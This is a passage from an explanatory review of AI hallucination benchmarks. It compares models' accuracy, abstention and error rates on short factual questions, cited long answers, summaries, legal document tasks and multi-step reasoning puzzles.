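The wrong-answer rates and the last two net scores were calculated from the published figures. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest conditional rate, but it answered so few questions correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, and the ten-point difference between their net scores comes entirely from how often they guessed.

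The best model also depended on the subject. Jackson and colleagues reported at the launch that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources, so the ranking might differ for questions about, say, Brazilian tax law. The researchers acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favor OpenAI's models if its wording suits them.

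### Knowledge and abstention from GPT-5 to GPT-6

The original version stayed in use until October 2026, long enough to compare several generations of models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results from near the end of that period for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was then offering only to selected users, and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Original version | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong-answer rate | Net score |
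|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42 |

The wrong-answer rate of OpenAI's models fell from 49% to 19% in less than a year. Part of the drop came with GPT-5.5, solely because it answered more questions correctly. The rest came with GPT-6 Astra, which answered slightly more questions correctly and abstained much more often.

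A rough calculation separates the effects of knowledge and abstention. With its actual accuracy of 63% but GPT-5's conditional rate of 81%, GPT-6 Astra would give wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 37 questions per hundred, or 30 questions. Knowledge would then account for 19 of the reduction of about 30 wrong answers per hundred questions between GPT-5 and Astra, and abstention for 11. The split changes if the calculation starts with abstention. GPT-5 with Astra's conditional rate of 51% would give 31 wrong answers, so abstention would account for 18 and knowledge for 12. Neither order is more correct, and both factors clearly mattered.

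Google's improvement came entirely from abstaining more often. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was four points lower than Gemini 3 Pro Preview's and five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had reached 55%, but Argon gave about a fifth as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It also left about 42% of questions unanswered or only partly answered, compared with about 18% for GPT-6 Astra.

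Argon and Astra have almost the same net score, but Argon answers more cautiously and makes fewer errors, while Astra gets more questions right. The two are about equally useful if a wrong answer does 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon is better when errors do more harm, as they often would in medicine or law, and Astra is better when the user can easily discard a bad suggestion.

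### Version 1.1 and the 4.2% figure

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Net scores were 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6. The version in the company's Intelligence Index, a ranking of general capability, has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each model answers them once, still without tools.

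The average changed little, but some models' rates changed more. Gemini 4 Argon's conditional rate was 15% on the original questions and 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's moved only from 51% to 50%. Joining the two series would therefore show Argon improving by 11 points in a month, even though the questions had changed. The difference between the models may be because faulty questions raised the measured rates of cautious models more. A model that answers only when it is fairly sure makes few mistakes of its own, so a handful of wrong reference answers can make up much of its measured error.

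| Version 1.1, early November 2026 | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong-answer rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 4–5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, but it also gave wrong answers about ten times as often as Argon, so the two models had the same net score. The approximate figures are calculated from the published net scores and rates.

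A news report confused the two Gemini models. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributed that rate to Carbon and called it the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, and the leaderboard showed the same rates in early November. The 4.2% almost certainly belongs to Argon. In September, Artificial Analysis had described Argon's rate as the lowest of any model scoring 45 or more on the Intelligence Index, and Voss's 45% threshold looks like a misreading of that score. Coincidentally, Carbon also answered between 4% and 5% of all questions incorrectly, so 4.2% can look plausible to a reader who confuses the two measures.

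Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives conditional rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have given fewer wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra, because it ranked second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. For example, if GPT-6 Astra failed to answer 40 of every 100 questions correctly, it gave 20 wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra would give about the same number if it failed to answer 34 correctly.

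The Intelligence Index now gives some credit for abstaining, which addresses part of the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that benchmarks reward guessing. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of the index on accuracy and another 5% on one minus the conditional hallucination rate. A model could earn the full 5% by declining every question, but it would lose the 10% for accuracy.

### Search, and why recall is still hard without it

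Obscure facts remain difficult for leading models, even compared with difficult reasoning. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Half the questions test knowledge and half test reasoning. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. The two halves may not be equally hard for people, so the gap is not a general measure of the two abilities. But it is evidence against the assumption that models have mastered recall and now fail mainly at reasoning.

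Search changes the task because a model no longer needs to have memorized the fact. In *New tools for building agents* (2025), OpenAI reported SimpleQA accuracy of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with web search and 88% for a search version of GPT-4o mini. Without search, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had originally scored 38% and 9%. Search gave GPT-4o a bigger gain than any later model achieved through recall alone by the end of 2025, and nearly closed the gap between the large model and the small one.

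SimpleQA is an unusually favorable test for search because its question writers had to find web pages that supported the answers. The questions and answers are also public, so a search may return a copy of the benchmark. Search helps much less with an obscure fact that isn't on any web page.

Knowledge stays useful even when a model has a search engine, because the model needs it to choose search terms. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting models to tools. A model that does not recognize the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve irrelevant pages. Search also introduces errors that a recall benchmark can't detect, such as misreporting a correct source.

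### Elementary tasks and repeated tries

An average accuracy of 97% on easy questions could mean that a model fails on the same few questions every time, or that it occasionally fails on almost any of them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Others use only text, such as simple sums or instructions with an unusual formatting rule.

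The researchers tested 18 models several times on each prompt. The top five got between 96% and 98% right on a single try, and they solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the necessary abilities. When every variant in a family had to be right on all four tries, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient score and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

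Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all sixteen questions correctly. If its errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would pass only 61% of families. The top models passed many more, which means that their errors cluster in a minority of families. The simple compounding formula is too pessimistic because it ignores this clustering.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks, presumably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong count or color.

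Kelly and colleagues chose the original prompts partly because models had failed them. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate four times on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a prompt only if at least one model made a mistake. It also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve and surprising when a leading model got it wrong. This selection makes models look less reliable than they are on elementary tasks in general. It probably also affects the 73%, because the filter would have removed more text prompts than visual ones if the five models had already mastered most of the easy text prompts.

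The benchmark tests counting, perception and following instructions more than recall. Its scores do not show whether models know more facts than they did a year ago, and neither knowledge nor search would help a model count the mugs. The scores matter more to someone who plans to run the same easy task many times without checking the results, since 10,000 runs at 97% accuracy would produce about 300 errors.

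## Benchmarks of long answers, conversations and document work

Researchers can score long answers by the share of claims that are false or unsupported, the number of such claims in each answer, or the share of answers that contain at least one. They can also assess whether the answer serves its purpose, since a legal memo can contain no false statements and still miss a crucial clause.

### Long answers on well-documented subjects

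In two established tests, LongFact and FActScore, a model writes a detailed answer and its claims are then checked one at a time. LongFact's questions are about concepts or particular things, such as people and places, while FActScore's prompts are requests for biographies. In 2025, OpenAI ran both tests on seven of its models without web access: GPT-4o, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and four GPT-5 models, three of which are also reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* presents the GPT-5 models as successors to the older ones. OpenAI then retested the five reasoning models with web access.

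| Lowest and highest hallucination rate | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, no web access | 0.8–5.9% | 1.1–9.6% | 3.7–37.7% |
| Five reasoning models, web access | 0.6–4.5% | 0.8–5.1% | 1.0–5.7% |

Even in long answers written without web access, the best models got only about one claim in a hundred wrong on LongFact. Error rates were much higher for biographies, where a model needs many specific facts about one person, but web access removed most of that difference. At a 1% error rate per claim, about a third of answers with forty independent claims would still contain at least one error.

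### How HalluHard checks a conversation

LongFact's subjects are easy in one respect, because the web covers them thoroughly. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, medicine and academic research, and 200 in coding.

HalluHard takes most of its legal questions from an earlier study of commercial legal research tools, summarized in Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. That study found that the tools hallucinated on at least one query in six, even though they retrieved documents before answering. One of the legal questions concerns a mechanic accused of assault, who had told a friend the night before that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether the friend may testify about the remark. The medical questions come from published clinical guidelines. Half the research questions come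 from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with between 5 and 30, all published by the end of 2023 so that the models could have seen them in training.

After the model answers, a second language model plays the user, reading the conversation and writing a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

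In law, medicine and research, the checking system extracts cited claims and examines up to five from each answer. For each claim, it searches the web, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects the relevant passages. A judge model then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Older automatic checkers read only the short extracts in search results, so they could miss details in a table or footnote.

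Fan and colleagues describe a model that cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

The whole claim counts as a hallucination if a source supports only part of it or if its legal citation has the wrong year or page, even when the claim itself is true. The rate therefore reflects whether a reader can rely on both the claim and its citation, and it will be higher than the share of claims that are false. However, the system never examines claims without citations, and it doesn't count a claim as a hallucination when a blocked website prevents the check.

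To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97% of decisions about whether a source was correctly cited and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. A model's rate could therefore be off by several percentage points, although an error of that size would not explain the largest differences between models.

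Code needs a different procedure because programmers seldom cite sources for it. The judge reads the whole response and looks for packages that do not exist, faulty installation commands, and calls to made-up functions or options. A response with even one such error fails.

### Search removes false references faster than false descriptions

The table gives the share of claims that failed in law, research and medicine, and the share of responses that failed in coding.

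| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

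The most quoted figure from the study is the 30% average for Claude Opus 4.5 with search, the best result of any system tested. The average is useful for ranking models, but it does not mean that 30% of what the model writes is false, because a failed claim in medicine counts the same as a failed response in coding.

Search helped most in research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking in law or to Claude Opus 4.5 in coding, where the small increases could be due to chance. By contrast, GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95% of the short questions in SimpleQA correctly, according to Fan and colleagues, which is close to the maximum possible because some of the test's questions are faulty.

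In the results for research questions, subtracting the claims with a bad reference from all the failed claims gives the share of claims citing a real source that did not fully support them.

| Per 100 research claims | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | No failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6 | 46 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 45 | 16 |
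| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7 | 23 | 70 |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing papers that do not exist. Claude Opus 4.5 also made half as many claims that misdescribed a real source. GPT-5.2-thinking made almost as many as before, but because it cited many more real sources, the unsupported share of its claims with a valid reference fell from about 66% to 49%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

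Some of the gap between the two models may come from their choice of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedia-like pages, GPT cited more research papers, and neither could open a PDF directly from a search result. A model that has read only a paper's abstract can cite the paper correctly and still get its methods wrong. Readers need longer to find this kind of error than an invented title, because the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

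### Later answers, larger models and more reasoning

In law, medicine and research, hallucination rates rose from the first answer to the third. Fan and colleagues found the same incorrect references recurring in later answers, and think models build on their earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references in its first answers, or 20%. Six other models repeated 4% to 13% of theirs.

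These repetitions are error propagation, but they may not account for the whole increase. Most bad references were not repeated, so many of the later errors must have been new. The follow-up questions also depend on the earlier answers and often ask for more detail, which could make them harder even if the model had made no earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to correct the first answer before continuing the conversation.

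In coding conversations, by contrast, later answers had lower hallucination rates. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a single function or bug, which leaves less room for invention.

Larger models did better in both families compared by size. The average hallucination rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, had an average rate 13 points lower without reasoning and 11 points lower with it. At least for these two releases, this contradicts the idea that newer models hallucinate more on complex tasks. All the models in the study date from 2025, so its absolute rates are probably too high for the best systems of late 2026.

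Reasoning had less consistent effects. It lowered the average rate by seven points for GPT-5 and five for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek's rates were about equal with and without it, at 77% and 76%. In Python, all three models failed more often when reasoning was on, with rates rising from 29% to 35% for GPT-5, from 23% to 30% for GPT-5.2 and from 49% to 60% for DeepSeek. Each figure comes from roughly 150 responses, so a difference of six or seven points for one model is weak evidence, but the rise in all three suggests the effect may be real.

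More reasoning effort did not always help either, as the results for legal questions show.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 29% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 34% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 26% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 45% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 45% | 1,073 |

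Both models cited over 40% more sources at their highest setting than at their lowest, and Fan and colleagues report that stronger reasoning tends to produce longer and more detailed answers. They checked at most five claims per answer, so they did not measure how many errors a full answer contained. If the number of claims also grew by 40%, each Claude Opus 4.5 answer would contain over a third more unsupported claims, because its error rate barely changed. Each GPT-5.2 answer would contain about a fifth fewer, because its rate fell by almost half. The rate per claim only partly shows this difference, but a person who has to check every citation in a brief would notice it.

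Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist or the height of a mountain that does not exist. Models abstained more often when the thing was invented and hallucinated more when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that scant mentions in the training data encourage models to guess. Models also abstained far more often on these questions than in long answers. Their growing tendency to abstain on short questions may therefore help less when a question calls for several paragraphs and some of the details are missing.

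### Summaries and Vectara's two test sets

When a model summarizes a text, all the facts it needs are in that text, so errors cannot come from gaps in its memory. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on summarization since 2023. It asks each model to summarize articles using only the information in them. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries counted as hallucinations, excluding articles the model declined to summarize.

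By late 2025, the leading models had similar scores near the top of Vectara's original ranking, which used 1,000 articles. Vectara replaced those articles with a set of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual describing which pins on a chip control how it starts up. The company also rewrote the prompt, which now forbids inference and limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length.

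Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new set, as Vectara had intended. The articles and instructions had both changed, so a worse score did not mean that a model had deteriorated. A chart that joined the two series would show a surge in hallucinations caused by the change of test.

Reasoning models did poorly in the new ranking. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had far more factual knowledge than Google's earlier models, yet it added or altered material in 13.6% of its summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. These results are some of the best evidence that more capable models can be less faithful to a source.

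It is harder to say how serious those changes were. A model that draws a correct conclusion from the article, or adds a true fact that the article omits, breaks Vectara's rules without misleading anyone about the world. Models trained to reason might do this more often. The error still matters to a lawyer who wants to know what a contract contains, but it is different from inventing a clause. The comparison is also between finished products, and Yu and colleagues warn that such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

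Vectara found higher hallucination rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and for longer articles than for shorter ones. Part of the increase with length could arise because Vectara scores whole summaries, and longer articles allow longer summaries with more claims that could be hallucinated. A model that writes longer summaries than other models is at the same disadvantage. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which help readers account for this, but a rate per claim would address it directly.

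Vectara benefits commercially when hallucination looks like a serious problem, and its announcement ends by recommending its own products. That is a reason to look for independent results, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong. A more specific weakness is that the ranking relies on one detector, HHEM. A systematic mistake by HHEM would affect every model's score and could affect some writing styles more than others. Vectara's own researchers cite the limitations of current detection methods in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents supplied by a search.) Their alternative, FaithJudge, shows a judge model examples of hallucinations labelled by people before asking it to assess a new response. It covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

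### Legal work in which one material error fails the task

The most demanding document tests give a model a set of files and ask for a finished piece of work. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, built the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) around imaginary client matters. Harvey describes each matter as a closed set of documents that an agent must search before writing the memo or report. In an example from LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), a client is buying a software company for $458 million. The agent must read eight major contracts and other papers, find the provisions that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memorandum for the deal team and the board. Graders check the memorandum against 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents, and the agent fails the task if it misses any criterion.

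Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark on 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. According to its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the best model in July was Claude Fable 5, which met 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models completed none. Claude Sonnet 5 took about 161 turns per task, compared with about 64 for Claude Fable 5, but completed only 5% of the tasks.

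The July version did not check separately for hallucinations. Harvey's studies with legal professionals then found that hallucinations strongly influenced which work lawyers preferred, so the two companies added a check. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* compares every document an agent produces with the files it received. An error is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and one material error reduces the task's score to zero even if the work meets every criterion. Three judge models grade each task. If only two find that the work meets every criterion, the task earns two-thirds of a point.

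| Version 1.1, early December 2026 | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

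Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it made about 200 material errors across the 120 tasks. A lawyer who judged its memos by how many of the relevant issues they covered would rate them highly, and could then pass on a false statement about a contract. OpenAI's Astra for Law, a specialized system with a built-in legal search index, met slightly fewer of the criteria but made only about four material errors across the same tasks.

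Hallucination is no longer the main reason Astra for Law fails. Four errors can reduce at most four tasks to zero, or about 3% of the total, yet the system lost 79% of the available points. Nearly all of that loss came from missing something the graders required. On a task with 57 criteria, a 94.4% success rate leaves about three unmet. The memo might be a good first draft for a lawyer who knows what to add, but checking only whether its statements are true will not reveal what it left out.

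Results on short factual questions are a poor predictor of results on these benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra usually guesses on AA-Omniscience when it cannot recall a fact, but it made a material error in at most about one in sixteen tasks when working from documents. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest factual accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but it made over ten times as many material errors as GPT-6.2 Astra in the legal work.

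OpenAI's models improved between September and November without a clear change in hallucination. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% and GPT-6 Astra 8.6%, but the difference between their error counts, about seven and four, is too small to interpret. More reasoning effort raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 8.1% at the medium setting to 15.0% at the maximum, but did not reduce its material errors. Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher at maximum effort than at medium, but made more material errors (0.75 per task, compared with 0.56).

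Claude Fable 5's 14.2% in July and Claude Fable 5.2's 7.2% in December are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had revised the tasks, replaced a single judge with three and added the penalty for hallucinations in between. Vals AI, another testing company, also runs Harvey's private tasks, but with different tools and grading, and says its results are not comparable with those from Artificial Analysis.

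The judges are GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, whose developers also have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis found little sign that judges favored their own developers' models, and averaging the three limits the influence of any one. But all three could miss the same subtle misreading of a contract, which would make the published number of material errors too low.

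## Tests of multi-step reasoning in mathematics, science and puzzles

A model can have every fact it needs and still reason badly. In several well-known studies from 2025, reasoning models given self-contained problems invented premises, wrote faulty proofs and failed suddenly on long puzzles. These studies are good evidence that errors increase with the length of a task. People often cite them as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more on complex work, but where the studies compare older models with newer ones, the newer ones usually do better. By late 2026, the best models could solve most research-level calculations of a kind that had defeated models in early 2025.

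### Invented edges in graph coloring

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines, or edges, joining some of them. Coloring a graph means giving each point a color so that no edge joins two points of the same color. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 500 graph-coloring problems, each with eight points and four colors. The prompt listed every edge and asked for a coloring or the answer "Impossible". Another version of the prompt described the same graphs as friendships between people, where friends don't want to wear the same color of shirt to a party.

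Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the solvable problems wrong in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the party version. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini made two errors in 5,000 answers. Nearly every model's most common mistake was to answer "Impossible" when a coloring existed.

Many of these mistakes involved an edge that was not in the question. An extra edge adds a constraint, which can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered "Impossible" 39 times in the mathematical version, and 33 of those answers would have been right if the edges it invented had existed. The same was true of 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 wrong "Impossible" answers in the party version. For Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the mathematical version, it was true of only 17 of 143, so invented edges were not the only cause. More knowledge or a search engine would not have prevented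 these hallucinations, because the prompt already listed every edge.

Since a trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer, Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test using only the final answers. Models most often invented the edge between the two highest-numbered points, so the researchers built solvable graphs that adding this edge would make unsolvable. Error rates rose for almost every model, which is good evidence that the invented edges caused wrong answers.

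Models were inventing edges in graphs before reasoning training became common. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Kaya Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check finished graph colorings. It typically claimed that two points of the same color were connected when there was no edge between them. Heyman and Zylberberg's earlier paper, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), tested four non-reasoning models, and each had error rates above 60% in some conditions. The reasoning models it tested did much better.

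Harder graphs still caused more errors. With 12 points and six colors, the error rates of o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, rose from almost zero to a few percent.

### Written proofs

Many mathematics benchmarks grade only the final number, so a model can score well with a flawed argument. For *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked ten reasoning models to prove 200 statements, from middle-school to undergraduate level. A proof passed only if the whole argument was sound. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 59.5% of the statements, while o1 and the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 proved 14%.

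Most of the faults were invalid steps, vague arguments, missing parts or hidden assumptions. For example, it is invalid to conclude from *a* < *b* and *c* < *d* that *a* − *c* < *b* − *d*. With 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, this would make 1 smaller than −3. A hidden assumption is a condition that the problem does not give, such as when a proof differentiates a function described only as continuous. Guo and colleagues treat hidden assumptions as a form of hallucination. Such assumptions resemble the invented edges, and a reader can easily miss them because every later step may be valid.

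The pass rates are probably a little too low. The grades from the judge model, another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly matched those from human graders, but it sometimes failed a proof for correctly using an unfamiliar theorem without proving it. It may also have favored the Gemini models, which came first and second.

Newer models did much better on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate rose from 14% to 37% between its January and May versions, and OpenAI's rose from 14% for o1 to 32.5% for o3. But on PersonQA, o3 gave about twice as many false answers as o1.

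Asking models to review their work for these faults made little difference. With three different review instructions, the May version of DeepSeek-R1 gave passing answers to between 32.5% and 37.5% of the problems, compared with 37% without any such instruction.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a controversial study from Apple, used puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved checkers, blocks and a river crossing.

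Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but began to fail at about eight disks. The accuracy of all five reasoning models eventually fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point their reasoning traces became shorter, although most were well below the length limit. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model with and without reasoning. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty and kept solving puzzles at sizes where the non-reasoning versions had already failed, but they too failed as the puzzles grew larger.

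Some of the apparent failures were faults in the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that models scored zero for not solving river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with solvable puzzles only. The number of steps alone was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with much shorter puzzles, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of moves solve them.

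Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short. One output stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution, several models used under 5,000 tokens to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

Token limits do not explain the failures at eight disks. The eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the models had 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and never ran out.

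A better explanation is that models have learned the method but occasionally make mistakes when carrying it out move by move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a version of the puzzle with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy fell as it would if small random errors accumulated.

Handing the repetitive work to a program helps, as expected if slips are the problem. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models solved only 1% of problems with very long chains of steps without tools, and 88% when they could write and run code. Later models also struggled with long puzzles when they lacked that help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp collapse in performance in tests that included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro.

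### Following a plan for hundreds of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured these slips directly by having models keep a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. The total starts at zero, and in each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it and reports the new total. If "apple" is 14 and "river" is −30, the totals after those two words are 14 and −16. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so any mistake is one of execution.

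The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, so the simple compounding formula would have been too optimistic.

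Accuracy might fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone did some harm. Adding errors lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

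Self-conditioning is different from error propagation, in which an old mistake carries forward into later totals. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The falling accuracy therefore reflects new mistakes.

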